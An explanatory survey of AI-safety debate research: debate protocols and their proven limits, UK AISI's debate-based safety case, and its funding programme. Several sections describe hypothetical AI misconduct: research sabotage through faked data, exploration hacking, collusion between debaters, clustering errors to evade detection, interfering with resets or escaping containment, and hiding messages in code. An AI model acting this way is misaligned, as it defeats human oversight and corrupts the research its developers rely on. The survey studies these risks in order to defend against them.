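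The other hope is a protocol that can detect whether the debaters could identify which part of an argument was wrong. In the factoring example, a model can use the mathematics behind the primality test to spot a false lemma quickly, but it has no comparable way to find which interval contains a factor. Such a protocol could accept some long, fragile arguments, as long as the debaters could locate any flaw, but it still wouldn't solve the whole ELK problem.

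Pfau suggested using questions such as "Does this textbook use theorem Y to prove theorem X?" to test how often stable arguments exist. The debaters, but not the judge, would see the proof. A dishonest debater could offer a different proof that is also correct, so the honest one would have to argue about which proof is more natural or standard. Pfau wasn't sure what independent evidence would look like in that case.

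### What the theory leaves out

The theorems assume that the two debaters have access to the same knowledge and skills. When a reader asked what happens if the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator doesn't, Irving replied that the estimator should be a similar model and should be able to see the prover's thoughts or context. If the prover is much stronger or very different, Irving expects it to find arguments that the estimator can't defend against. The estimator also needs more computing power than the prover, and UK AISI asks whether a better protocol could reduce the difference.

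Completeness also requires the prover to judge the estimator's errors accurately enough to know which subclaim to pick. Real arguments will usually have at least one fragile step as well. For example, a model may begin by interpreting a vague question, and if it gets the meaning wrong, later evidence won't help. The first version of the theory treated such steps as known to everyone, which UK AISI calls unrealistic for debates in ordinary language. UK AISI suggests that an accidental mistake at such a step may do less damage than a deliberate one, but nobody has formally proved this.

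The protocol also lacks the back-and-forth of the 2018 design. The estimator can respond only with probabilities, not arguments, so a person never hears the best case against the prover. A debater might also hide information in the way it words subclaims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that later protocols can bring back counterarguments without the obfuscation.

Human error remains a problem even if both debaters play perfectly. Another reader asked what would happen if people always rated gloomy claims as improbable and cheerful ones as probable. The prover writes the subclaims, so it could word them to exploit this bias. The estimator would then lose points either for disagreeing with people or for being inconsistent. Irving called this a big issue, particularly because many organisations plan to use scalable oversight for automated safety research, and people like to be optimistic that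 a new safety scheme will work.

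## The 2026 sensitivity protocol and the limit it proves

In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a debate protocol that handles the same problems as prover-estimator debate with much simpler rules. Neither debater has to estimate probabilities. One debater, Alice, splits her claim into subclaims and answers each one yes or no. The other, Bob, either shows that the split is too sensitive to small errors or picks a subclaim at random to pursue. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better on these problems if it has only black-box access to human judgment, meaning it can ask for judgments but can't use any knowledge of how people produce them. The second result matters more for research strategy because it rules out a whole family of possible improvements.

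### Sampling instead of searching

In Li and colleagues' running example, an AI agent has written a social science paper that relies on a statistical assumption. Alice defends the paper and claims that most published research supports the assumption. Suppose there are 99 published papers on the assumption. The debate runs as follows.

1. Alice answers the original question yes or no.
2. She splits the claim into q subclaims and answers each of them. A rule M, agreed in advance, combines the answers. If the result contradicts what she said about the claim, she loses.
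3. Bob calculates how sensitive the result is to errors in her answers. If the sensitivity is above a limit ρ, she loses.
4. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, using odds that come from the same calculation. Alice has to defend her answer to it, and they go back to step 2.
5. After d splits, a person answers the last subclaim. Alice wins if the person agrees with her.

Suppose Alice says that 66 of the 99 papers support the assumption. If a majority doesn't actually support it, at most 49 papers do, so at least 17 of her 66 answers are wrong. Even without knowing which ones, Bob has at least a 17 in 66 chance, or about 26%, of picking a wrong answer if he chooses one of the 66 at random.

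Now suppose she says 50. A single wrong answer would make the claim false, and checking one paper at random would find it only 2% of the time, so Bob might have to check all 50 papers. The rules let him reject the argument as too sensitive instead. Li and colleagues consider this a natural restriction, because people should be very suspicious of an argument that relies on fuzzy judgments and fails if any one of them is wrong.

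The same thing happens in the factoring example. Alice's claim that none of ten intervals contains a factor depends on all ten answers being right. This exceeds the sensitivity limit of 4, so she loses immediately, without Bob having to find the factor. Alice could get past this check by using only two intervals at a time, but for a 2,048-bit number she would need about 2,000 splits to get down to single numbers. The protocol therefore needs to limit depth as well as sensitivity.

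### Fractional block sensitivity

In step 3, Bob calculates a quantity called fractional block sensitivity. A *sensitive block* is a set of subclaims for which reversing all of Alice's answers reverses the verdict. If she counts 66 supporting papers, any 17 of them form a sensitive block, but if she counts only 50, each one is a sensitive block by itself.

Give every sensitive block B a weight w_B of zero or more, with the restriction that the blocks containing any one subclaim may have a total weight of at most 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the largest total weight that this allows:

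fbs = max Σ_B w_B, subject to Σ_{B∋i} w_B ≤ 1 for every subclaim i.

With 50 supporting papers, each paper can have a weight of 1, so the total is 50. With 66, the papers can be arranged in a circle to form 66 blocks of 17 neighbouring papers, with each paper in 17 blocks. If each block has a weight of 1/17, the blocks containing any one paper add up to exactly 1, which is the limit for each paper. The total weight of all the blocks is then 66/17, or about 3.9, which Li and colleagues round to 4.

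If the weights had to be whole numbers, only three separate blocks of 17 papers would fit, with 15 left over. This whole-number version is an older measure called block sensitivity. *Certification complexity of Boolean functions* (2026) traces the fractional version to work by Tal in 2013.

This is the same ρ as in prover-estimator debate, where a dishonest estimator could do the most damage by doubting a random block of this kind all at once.

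The definition is a linear program, a problem of maximising a sum within limits that are also sums. Every linear program has a partner, called its dual, and here the two have the same optimal value. The dual gives a weight t_i to each subclaim instead of each block:

fbs = min Σ_i t_i, subject to t_i ≥ 0 and Σ_{i∈B} t_i ≥ 1 for every sensitive block B.

*Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) describes the first problem as packing and the second as hitting. The hitting problem is to assign the least total weight to the subclaims such that the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1.

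Bob picks subclaim i with probability equal to its weight t_i divided by the total weight. If Alice is lying about the main claim, her wrong answers form a sensitive block, because correcting them would change the verdict. That block has weight at least 1 and the total is at most ρ, so Bob picks a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρ.

The weights are all equal for the 66 papers, but other arguments need unequal ones. Suppose a claim holds only if Alice has interpreted the question correctly and at least two of three studies support it, and she answers yes to all four subclaims. A wrong interpretation would overturn the claim, and so would two studies that don't support it. The weights with the smallest total are 1 for the interpretation and 1/2 for each study, which add up to 2.5. Bob therefore checks the interpretation 40% of the time and each study 20% of the time. Whichever way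 Alice is lying, he has at least a 40% chance of checking a wrong answer.

In this example, the essential step adds only 1 to the sensitivity, so an argument can survive a fragile step or two.

### What the protocol guarantees

A lie survives each split, in the sense that Alice is still defending something false, with a probability of at least 1/ρ. After d splits, a lying Alice therefore loses with a probability of at least 1/ρ^d. With ρ = 4, q = 99 and d = 5,

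ρ^d = 4⁵ = 1,024, and q^d = 99⁵ ≈ 9.5 billion.

The second number is how many final subclaims the complete argument contains. If Alice is lying, she loses at least one debate in 1,024 on average, and after about 4,700 debates on the same question there is a 99% chance that she has lost at least once. She gives 99 answers at each of five splits in a debate, so those debates take about 2.3 million answers, roughly 1/4,000 of the complete argument. If Bob can predict human judgments, he needs to call in a person to judge the end of a debate only when he disagrees with Alice.

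This protocol improves on the 2025 one in two main ways. Its guarantee against lies holds for each question separately, while the earlier guarantee held only on average over many questions. Honesty is also now a dominant strategy for both debaters. An honest Alice who knows all the answers wins every debate whatever Bob does, and Bob's sampling works against any Alice. For a rule like "most of the papers agree", a short program could do Bob's job instead of an AI, even with 99 subclaims, which is far too many for the estimator in the 2025 theorem. Bob's calculation could still become hard if M were complicated, because the linear program has a condition for every sensitive block and there can be nearly 2^q such blocks.

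The class of problems has not grown. Alice still needs a sturdy argument and must still know the answer to every subclaim that might come up.

The second requirement is strict. Suppose an honest Alice says that 66 papers support the assumption but is mistaken about three of them. Her claim is still true, because the other 63 are a majority. But if Bob picks one of the three, she has to defend something false. If she makes this many mistakes in the final split of every debate, she will lose about 4.5% of the time, while a liar who knows all the other answers might lose only once in 1,024 debates. A developer who rewarded Alice by win rate would then reward lying over honesty. Occasional slips by human judges would have a similar effect, although the developer could ask other people to recheck each question Alice loses on.

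Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a correct verdict does not control what else the transcript conveys to the judge.

### Why no black-box protocol can do better

In the July 2026 revision of their prover-estimator paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues still listed as an open question whether debate needs stable arguments. Li and colleagues answered that question for protocols with black-box access.

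The example of the 50 supporting papers shows why. Suppose a checker can look up the human verdict on only ten of them. However it chooses, there is some paper it looks up at most 20% of the time. In a second world, people would reject that paper but make all their other judgments the same way. Alice's claim is true in the first world and false in the second, but at least 80% of the time the checker sees the same evidence in both and gives the same answer, so it can't be reliable in both.

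The general theorem applies this reasoning to a whole tree of subclaims. Suppose every split has a fractional block sensitivity of at least ρ, and the checker makes m lookups. Then there is always a second world in which the right answer is reversed, but the checker's chance of accepting the claim changes by at most m/ρ^d. A checker that is right with probability 1 − ε in both worlds therefore needs

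m ≥ (1 − 2ε) · ρ^d.

For ρ = 4, d = 5 and 99% reliability, the minimum is 1,004 lookups. The protocol runs 4,700 debates with one lookup each, which is less than five times the minimum. Li and colleagues call their protocol instance-optimal because the number of lookups it needs grows in line with the minimum for each particular argument, not just for the hardest ones.

The theorem's limit holds even if an honest Bob and the judge act together as the checker, see the entire tree from the start, and can talk to Alice as much as they like. This is because Alice may be lying, and only a lookup can tell the two worlds apart.

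Lookups here include both questions put to real people and Bob's own predictions of what people would say, so the bound doesn't contradict doubly-efficient debate or the logarithmic bound that Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved in February 2026. Those results limit the judge's work, whereas Li and colleagues' theorem concerns the debaters' effort in finding the flaw.

The bound applies to a particular argument, so a more robust argument for the same claim would take less work to check. It also assumes that the final questions are all different. If all 50 papers relied on the same survey, and only its soundness was in doubt, one answer would be enough. The mathematics isn't entirely new, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan's 2016 work on combining functions already implied the same ρ^d scale when the final answers are independent.

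UK AISI had asked for impossibility results as well as guarantees in its research agenda, and this one helps researchers decide what to work on next. New rules about who speaks or how the rewards work might make debaters easier to train, or reduce the number of debates by a constant factor, but they won't make a long, fragile argument easy to check. To make checking easy, researchers have to find a sturdier argument or use some structure in human judgment.

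### Opening the black box

Shamir's 1992 proof is a famous example from complexity theory of what such structure can do. It shows that a single powerful machine, with no opposing debater, can convince a weak checker of the answer to any problem in PSPACE, even if the checker doesn't trust the machine. This works for fragile arguments too.

The proof turns logic into arithmetic by replacing "x and y" with xy, and "x or y" with 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). These formulas give the usual answers when x and y are 0 or 1, but they also work for other numbers. If x is 3 and y is 5, for example, then xy is 15. This lets the checker test the machine's claims at random points, where a single wrong answer among a million right ones causes errors almost everywhere. Two different polynomials of degree 1,000 in a single variable can agree at no more than 1,000 points, so if the machine makes a false claim about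 such a polynomial and the checker picks one of a million points at random, it will miss the error at most 0.1% of the time.

Nobody can use Shamir's method with human judgment. The theory represents each question as a string of 0s and 1s, but the method would require asking how a person would answer a string with a 3 in it. No such question exists, and made-up answers would be very unlikely to form a polynomial.

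A result *relativises* if it still holds when everyone involved gets access to the same black box. The theorem that debate can solve any problem in PSPACE relativises, because the debaters can settle their last disagreement by querying the box, but Shamir's theorem does not. Chen and colleagues report that UK AISI's alignment team thinks a result about interactive proofs has to relativise to be relevant to AI safety. This is a rule of thumb, and an exception would be welcome, since methods that don't relativise are often more powerful. Researchers who follow the rule strictly have to accept that a debate protocol that treats human judgment as a black box can't get below ρ^d.

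Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could adapt Shamir's method to people, since this would essentially require reading the code that implements human judgment. They think a weaker assumption might still help. They also suggest that a protocol could exploit the limits on Alice's computing power, perhaps by using the fact that Bob can solve the same problems.

Chen and colleagues have worked out one case between a black box and fully readable code. If the box's answers fit a low-degree polynomial and a standard cryptographic problem is hard, a single AI can prove its result to a checker who makes only one lookup, even if every step of the argument is essential. Their example is a large database such as the web, because any table of yes-or-no entries can be extended into such a polynomial. They don't suggest that human judgment has this form. They see the result as a first step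 towards handling boxes whose answers a simple machine learning model could learn, which may describe people better, but they leave that case open.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest a more practical way round the limit, which is to keep fragile arguments away from human judgment where possible. Debaters could write the mathematical parts of an argument in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, and leave the less precise parts to debate. They hope that arguments which depend on every detail are mostly mathematical, while arguments about the real world mostly rest on many pieces of evidence. This seems reasonable for much of empirical science. The method wouldn't help with a legal opinion that depends on ten separate interpretations of a contract, because a single misreading changes the result and a computer can't check any of the interpretations.

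### Debaters who have to learn the judge

Human judgments do have plenty of structure, since language models can predict so many of them. The theory so far assumes that debaters already have this ability. In November 2026, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues asked how debaters could acquire it in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*. They argue that AI's advantage over people probably comes less from raw computing power than from having learned facts about the world that people haven't, so a theory of debate should explain how debaters learn from training.

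In their model, the judge belongs to a known class of possible judges, but the debaters don't know which one they have. In each round they get a new question. A Proposer gives an answer and a Responder argues against it. Both then see the judge's verdict, but never the correct answer. Lechner and colleagues count how many wrong answers the Proposer gives.

Even with a perfect judge, the choice of reward can make a big difference. One example has a single question with two possible answers and two possible arguments. One argument convinces the judge of the truth whatever the Responder says. If the Proposer uses the other argument, the judge accepts the Responder's view. The Proposer starts with a random answer and argument and keeps them as long as they win.

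If the Responder always agrees, there is a one-in-four chance that the Proposer starts with the wrong answer and the weak argument, wins, and gives the wrong answer in every later round. The average is therefore at least 250 mistakes over 1,000 rounds, compared with at most 1.5 in total if the Responder always objects. But the usual objective scores Responders by their worst-case losses, and in the worst case the Proposer's arguments are unanswerable and every Responder loses every round. A Responder that always agrees therefore scores as well as any other. Lechner and colleagues fix this by not counting rounds that no Responder could have won.

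This fix isn't always enough. The 2026 paper constructs another case in which opposing debaters can still get half of the answers wrong, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. It suggests that training cooperating models might be a promising and underexplored alternative. But the cooperating debaters in this case share the goal of learning the right answers, and developers turned to debate because they can't assume a model has that goal.

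The results on unreliable judges are more worrying for debate. In one example, cooperating debaters with a perfect judge make fewer than nine mistakes on average, however long they continue. But if an average of 100 verdicts out of 300 are wrong, no strategy can guarantee fewer than 150 mistakes on average, which is no better than guessing. More generally, if d is the number of mistakes the best fixed strategy may make while learning from a perfect judge, k wrong verdicts can in some cases lead to a number of mistakes proportional to d·k. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, k wrong labels need only add about k mistakes, plus terms that grow more slowly.

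These examples from Lechner and colleagues show that having a winning honest strategy, which Li and colleagues prove, doesn't guarantee that debaters will learn it. Lechner and colleagues built the examples to be difficult, so they don't show how real models would fare with real judges. A known class of judges is one kind of structure that a black box lacks, but Lechner and colleagues use it only to study learning, not to design a protocol that checks fragile arguments with less than ρ^d work.

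## The UK AI Security Institute's safety case built on debate

Even if honest debaters can win, training may not produce honest play, and human judges may be wrong. In May 2025 the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, set out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate. It did so in a sketch of a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a stated setting. Much of the evidence didn't exist yet, and filling those gaps became the team's research agenda.

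### Working backwards from the argument

UK AISI started from a coordination problem in alignment research. Which work is most useful depends on what everybody else is doing, and researchers who can't see how the problems connect tend to pick ones that are elegant or easy to test. A team that first writes down the safety argument it would like to make can see what is missing. Specialists can then work on the gaps in parallel without having to understand the whole plan. *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (Pfau, 2025) describes this as splitting a broad safety claim into parts that people can settle with proofs or experiments.

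The team started with honesty because a dishonest superintelligent system could hide what people most needed to know. People could ask an honest system whether a plan might cause harm, or assign it further alignment research without fearing sabotage. Honesty is also easier to define than most other alignment goals. The safety case defines it as giving correct answers, although the team would like a weaker definition that allows for honest mistakes.

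UK AISI wanted "asymptotic guarantees", proofs that a training process will produce the desired behaviour given enough good human data, training time and network capacity. The team thought experiments on current models might provide too little evidence about stronger ones, and a complete formal proof about a real system was probably out of reach. Debate suited this approach because it already had theorems about what happens when both sides play well. The theory also had a known gap, because obfuscated arguments can make honesty far harder than deception.

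### The research agent

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, imagine a company that uses an AI system, slightly better than people, for its own AI research. One copy, the oracle, discusses research ideas with staff but can't run code. Another, the agent, works in a data centre with no outside connection. Developers send the agent a question, let it use the machines freely for perhaps 12 hours, and receive something like a research paper. They then reset the data centre. Each run replaces one or two weeks of human work.

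The agent might sabotage the research by faking data, running misleading experiments or putting false claims in the paper. The company tries to prevent this in four steps.

1. It chooses a low-stakes setting, where a few bad decisions can't do much damage.
2. It trains the system through debate. A second AI, which imitates human judges, decides who wins.
3. It looks for evidence that neither debater is avoiding strategies that would score well. Buhl and colleagues call this an exploration guarantee.
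4. It keeps training the system during use. Every answer and action goes to a debate on a question such as "is this the right next action?", and the company retrains the system after every k decisions.

The finished paper gets a stricter check. A version of the model trained as a checker debates the paper n times, and the company uses the paper only if it passes every time. If each debate independently had a 50% chance of catching a false paper, ten debates would miss about one false paper in a thousand. But a paper with a flaw that the judges can't recognise would pass all ten.

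The low-stakes condition has a mathematical form. Let r be the most harm one decision can do, T the total number of decisions and ε′ the share the system gets wrong after training. Ignoring constant factors, the total harm compared with a perfectly aligned system is at most

r·k·√T + r·ε′·T.

Dividing by T gives the average harm per decision, r·k/√T + r·ε′. With k = 100, the first term is 0.1r after a million decisions and 0.01r after a hundred million, while the second term stays the same. Continued training can correct for changes in the questions, but not for errors that the debates fail to catch.

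The safety case makes four claims about this agent. The oracle would need a similar argument, covering dangers such as persuading or blackmailing staff.

### Learning to play well

The company must first show that training has brought both debaters close to their best play, so that neither could gain much by changing its policy. Buhl and colleagues divide this into three claims. The first is that a pair of good debaters exists that needs only realistic computing power, which is a theoretical question. The second is that training has stopped improving the debaters, which developers can see from the scores. The third is that the debaters have stopped near the best possible play, rather than settling into habits that neither can improve on alone.

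This last part has the least support. Computers can quickly solve games in which one player commits first if every option fits in a table, but a debate has too many options to fit. Buhl and colleagues named exploration hacking, in which a debater deliberately avoids strategies that training would reinforce, as the main way this could fail. They called this "mostly a hunch" and left the box for evidence blank. They had no good evidence that training wouldn't get stuck. They also assumed that the model wasn't clever enough to manipulate how training changed its weights.

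A commenter on UK AISI's forum version argued that debaters would probably keep improving with more training, so developers would need some way to tell when the debaters were good enough to bring out what the model knows.

Later theoretical results both support and weaken this claim. Li and colleagues' 2026 protocol makes honesty a dominant strategy, but Lechner and colleagues showed that debaters may still fail to learn it.

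### Whether winning means being right

Good play must also lead to correct answers on all but a small share ε′ of questions. Developers can't check this directly because they use debate on questions whose answers they can't check. Buhl and colleagues introduce a hypothetical process, M, which writes out every possible argument and counterargument and consults the simulated judge at the end of every branch. M would take far too much computation to run. They argue that debate gives nearly the same answers as M, and that M's answers are nearly always true.

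Obfuscated arguments could undermine the first of these steps. In the factoring example, M would examine every interval and reject the lie, but the liar can win a debate because the honest side has to guess which interval to pursue.

A repaired protocol needs a proof that this won't happen. The sketch appeared a month before prover-estimator debate was published, so Buhl and colleagues could say only that they were optimistic about it. The theorem, as corrected in July 2026, provides the proof for sturdy arguments whose subclaims the prover can answer. It also shows that suitable debaters of reasonable size exist if each split has only a few subclaims. The company needs this result for its claim about training, but the theorem doesn't show that training will find such debaters.

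No protocol of this kind can guarantee that M is right. Some truths may be hard to defend step by step, such as an experienced researcher's judgment about which project will work. A false claim might also survive because a debater uses a term in different senses in different subclaims, as with "its displacement" in the iceberg debate. Buhl and colleagues noted that cross-examination prevents this, but that the version of prover-estimator debate they knew did not. The fresh copy of the prover in the July 2026 version gives some protection.

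M also depends on the simulated judge. Random mistakes should average out during training, but shared human biases won't, and the simulator might misrepresent what people think to help the debaters. Buhl and colleagues suggested comparing human verdicts with known answers in subjects such as mathematics, but warned that people might do worse on questions nobody can check. They expected getting good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case.

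Finally, the stability condition requires that small errors not change M's answers, because trained debaters will only approximate M. The safety case left the evidence box for this condition blank too. The team hoped that a later protocol might avoid the condition, but Li and colleagues' 2026 limit rules this out for any protocol that treats human judgment as a black box and must reach correct verdicts efficiently. Researchers can still look for a more stable version of M, or for a definition of honesty that requires less than correctness.

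### Staying honest and tolerating errors

An agent that was honest in training might behave differently on unfamiliar questions, or might only have pretended to share its developers' aims. Buhl and colleagues therefore propose that training continue during deployment. If the company runs a debate on every action and retrains the agent often enough, the agent faces the same pressure during deployment as it did in training. The company would have to show that updates reach every copy in time. This argument fails in high-stakes settings, because retraining the agent after a catastrophe is too late.

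The last claim is that the remaining errors can't add up to a disaster. Buhl and colleagues assume that every error does as much harm as an adversary could make it do. They suppose that sabotaging a paper takes at least Z bad actions, and calculate whether an agent with a known error rate could take that many in one run.

Suppose Z is 10, a run has 1,000 actions and the error rate is 0.1%, so the average run contains one error. If errors are independent, about one run in nine million contains ten or more. But a scheming agent could make ten errors in one run and none in the next nine, which would sabotage a tenth of the papers with the same average error rate. UK AISI recognised the general problem in its agenda, noting that standard learning theory treats the remaining errors as random, but in the worst case the model chooses when to make them. The safety case therefore needs evidence about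 how errors cluster as well as how often they occur.

Resetting the data centre is meant to stop the agent from coordinating across runs. Buhl and colleagues note that the agent might interfere with the reset, or that copies of it might coordinate without communicating because they are the same underlying model. They worked through the argument only for research sabotage, and left escape from the data centre and malicious code to be covered by similar arguments.

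A commenter on the forum version of UK AISI's sketch expected the debaters, the simulated judge or all three together to persuade people to let them out. One author agreed that the low-stakes claim was the weakest part, and that the sketch should have put more emphasis on the possibility that the company might not follow its own set-up. The team had spent less time on this claim because it hoped to move on to high-stakes settings, which would need a different argument. The author still expected a period in which other controls could contain the agent while debate caught subtler sabotage.

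The commenter and the team disagreed partly about timing. The commenter doubted there would be much of a gap between AI good enough to help and AI far beyond people, but the sketch depends on a period when systems are only slightly superhuman. Buhl and colleagues argue that during that period a carefully contained system could do the alignment research needed for later, more dangerous ones.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases from the perspective of established safety engineering. In industries where failures can kill people, engineers use safety cases to guide how they reduce hazards throughout a system's life, but alignment researchers have mostly used them to justify a system after development. The debate sketch covers training and continued use, but it takes for granted many of the company's operating procedures, which would be a large part of a safety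 case in those industries.

### Systematic human error

Irving's proposal for handling human bias lets Bob, the debater attacking the claim, overrule human answers on up to a fraction ε of questions. Bob would have to commit to his choices in advance, since otherwise he could overrule whichever answer hurt him. A complete list of his choices would be far too long to write, so *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* uses a saved copy of Bob, called Cliff, instead.

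1. The debaters receive the question, and the developer saves Cliff before the argument begins.
2. The developer asks Cliff about a random sample of ordinary questions. If ε is 1%, he should want to overrule about ten in a thousand at most.
3. Alice and Bob debate. Whenever they need a human answer, the developer restores Cliff to his saved state and asks whether to overrule it. If he says yes, Bob chooses the answer.

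Cliff can't adapt to the course of the debate because he has no memory of it. But he may have to work out a great deal before it starts, and Irving didn't know how to build up Cliff's choices gradually.

Wei Dai, a frequent critic of such proposals, pointed out a problem with measuring ε against all possible questions. Suppose a debate is about one computer program, and a perfect oracle can tell whether any program will eventually stop. The answers that bear on that one program are a tiny fraction of all the oracle's answers, so Bob can overrule all of them, and Alice will struggle to prove anything. Measuring ε against the questions that actually come up in debates would prevent this, but those may be the strange questions on which people are least reliable.

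Wei Dai also asked how to measure ε when many questions have no known answers. Irving suggested giving some questions to larger teams of experts with more time, then comparing their answers with the usual ones. Alternatively, developers could raise ε until the system stopped making useful progress, then lower it slightly. Irving said this option "isn't amazing", since it bases the safety margin on how high ε can go before the system stops being useful.

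In the comments on UK AISI's forum version, Wei Dai and Irving disagreed about questions that people have never thought about. Wei Dai argued that people handle these through philosophy, which is slow and easily led astray, so a powerful debater could push them into conclusions that are hard to reverse. Irving proposed that the system recognise such questions and decline to answer them. Physicists, for example, knew the speeds and sizes at which they had tested Newton's laws before they had a better theory, so they could have recognised when a question fell outside that range. Declining questions would make the AI less useful, which Irving thought acceptable unless competition made perfect answers essential. Wei Dai replied that nobody can say where philosophical theories are reliable.

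Evidence about human judges gives some reason for concern. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed earlier work in which simple oversight methods seemed to succeed. They found that the human evaluators probably did well partly because they knew things the models didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve. UK AISI has since presented the human side of scalable oversight, including how to combine judges' responses, as a research area for outside scientists.

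### Exploration hacking

Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that a model tries. Suppose Bob knows a decisive objection to Alice's argument but deliberately withholds it. Because he never raises it, he is never rewarded for it, and training can't teach him to use it. The debaters' scores level off, and training looks finished even though Bob is still withholding the objection.

Buhl and colleagues thought this problem was easier to define than scheming. If the reward is trustworthy, developers only have to know whether the model is passing up a substantial reward, and don't have to find out what its goals are. The paper suggests several ways to look for this.

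- Train another model to predict how much reward further exploration would bring.
- Take many answers from a trusted model and keep the best. If extra attempts raise its score, training should produce a similar improvement in the suspect model.
- Use ARC-style heuristic explanations to work out whether the scores levelled off because play is nearly perfect or because the model stopped exploring.
- Keep Alice fixed and train Bob to beat her. If her reward barely falls, she was probably not exploration hacking.

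The last test assumes that Bob is trying, so it could miss a case where both debaters hold back. Buhl and colleagues said that they did not yet know how to get a guarantee, and expected that it would require new methods for looking inside the model.

A commenter on UK AISI's forum version argued that this moves most of the alignment problem into one assumption. For example, a model might know a long password that people could check but would never guess, and that random exploration wouldn't produce. A guarantee strong enough to cover this case would have to make the model reveal anything it knows that people can verify, which is close to solving ELK. The commenter thought developers could handle particular cases at moderate levels of ability. The objection is serious if debate is meant to provide worst-case guarantees, but much less serious if it is used with the limited system in the sketch.

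The safety case also relies on exploration guarantees to prevent collusion. If Bob ignores a flaw to help Alice deceive the judge, he gives up the reward for pointing it out, and a working test would detect that. The safety case does less to address collusion with the judge. The hope is that a much weaker model could do the judging and would be incapable of exploration hacking.

Researchers have begun to test the problem. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues built models that resist training meant to draw out their abilities. They tried countermeasures on these models and audited frontier models for the same tendency. The purpose-built models let researchers compare defences, but a defence that works on them may still fail on a model that learned to hold back on its own.

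### Harmful choices among good answers

Even an agent that scores perfectly can cause harm if a task has many equally good solutions. Over many coding tasks, it might always choose correct programs that make a later break-in easier, or hide messages to itself in variable names. A debate about whether the code works would not reveal either problem. Pfau and Irving called for "unexploitable search", a method of choosing solutions that leaves the agent no room to serve a hidden aim.

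In the proposed game, Bob secretly picks a category of outputs to call "evil", and Alice then submits a solution. Alice wins if her solution falls outside the category. Bob wins if it falls inside and he can produce another solution outside the category that scores about as well.

Suppose four programs work equally well and one has a hidden weakness. If Alice always submits that one, Bob can call it evil, submit one of the other three and win every time, even if he doesn't know what is wrong with it. If she chooses at random, the best Bob can do is call three programs evil and submit the fourth, and she wins a quarter of the time. Training should therefore push Alice towards choosing at random, which prevents her from using her choices to carry out a plan.

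In the only equilibrium with unlimited computing power, Alice chooses uniformly among all the high-scoring answers. Pfau and Irving also assume that a harmful answer has a harmless counterpart that scores about as well, so at least half of Alice's answers will be harmless. They did not know how the game would behave with limited computing power.

One commenter objected that the game could make a good model worse. If Alice always avoided harmful answers, Bob could call all the harmless ones evil, and she would do better by being harmful half the time. One author replied that there are so many ways to be harmless that a model that always behaves well is already choosing almost at random. An agent that serves one hidden aim across many tasks has far fewer options and is easier for Bob to predict. How well this reply works depends on how common harmful solutions are among the good ones, which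 the game doesn't measure.

The commenter preferred to penalise the agent for departing from what a careful person would do next. The author thought this would limit the system to human ability and require a continuing supply of human demonstrations. The author suggested testing the game by first training a model to write code with vulnerabilities, then seeing whether the game brought the rate of vulnerabilities back to normal.

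### The state of the evidence

In May 2025, theory supported parts of the safety case's first three claims. Complexity theory addressed whether good debaters exist and whether good play leads to M's answers, although the main proof was still unpublished. Known results on online learning supported continued training. Only the link between debate and correct answers had been tested in experiments, and Buhl and colleagues described the results as mixed: debate helped judges when the debaters had information that the judges lacked, but not reliably otherwise. Most of the experiments used the same reading-comprehension dataset and short, simple debates. The exploration guarantee, the stability of real arguments and the number of bad actions needed for sabotage had no support from theory or experiments.

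Members of the team have since become more doubtful about using AI for alignment research, even when the AI isn't scheming. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that much of this research consists of "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Training pushes an agent's mistakes towards the kinds that reviewers are least likely to notice. People may be unable to evaluate some of the agent's arguments, and copies of one model are likely to make the same errors.

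Bowkis and colleagues now warn that debate, which was meant to help with tasks like these, may not work because neither it nor similar protocols have a good way to combine correlated evidence. Ten experiments that rely on the same benchmark provide much weaker evidence than ten independent ones. A safety assessment that counts them as independent will be overconfident, even if every result is correct.

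## Funding and people behind the debate programme

Few alignment researchers had the skills to fill the gaps in the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI)'s safety case. UK AISI needed complexity theorists to improve the protocols, learning theorists and game theorists to find out whether training would lead to honest play, and cognitive scientists to find out where human judges go wrong. In July 2025 it launched a fund to recruit them. Within a year, some of the people who led its debate work had left to start a nonprofit.

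The programme had already moved with Geoffrey Irving more than once. He helped invent debate at OpenAI, worked on doubly-efficient debate at Google DeepMind, and then became chief scientist at UK AISI.

### Turning gaps into research problems

UK AISI wanted new alignment methods partly because it expected the main alternative, AI control, to become inadequate as models grew more capable. AI control is a set of safety measures, such as AI monitors and human audits, meant to work even if a model is trying to defeat them. The institute wrote in *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* that control does not reliably scale past a certain level of ability, because the models become too hard for human auditors to check. It named debate first among the alignment methods it hoped to improve.

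The plan was to divide alignment into problems that universities and companies could work on separately. Together, the methods would have to reward good behaviour that people can't efficiently judge, stop the errors left after training from forming patterns that undermine people's intentions, and get AI assistants to do their best when helping people supervise. These requirements correspond to three weak points in the debate safety case: human judgment, the clustering of errors and exploration hacking.

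*Our priority research areas* groups UK AISI's questions by academic discipline, from the most theoretical to the most empirical, so that specialists can find those in their own field. For complexity theorists, UK AISI asks whether one of the factors in the bound on the estimator's size in prover-estimator debate can be removed or proved necessary.

If the bound grew like 1/η instead of 1/η², where η is the allowed error, the factor of about 168 billion in the earlier example would fall to 409,600.

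Another question is how to bring back counterarguments and cross-examination without also bringing back obfuscated arguments. UK AISI suggests looking at multi-prover interactive proofs, in which a checker questions two machines separately, so that neither can adjust its answers to fit the other's, and then compares the answers.

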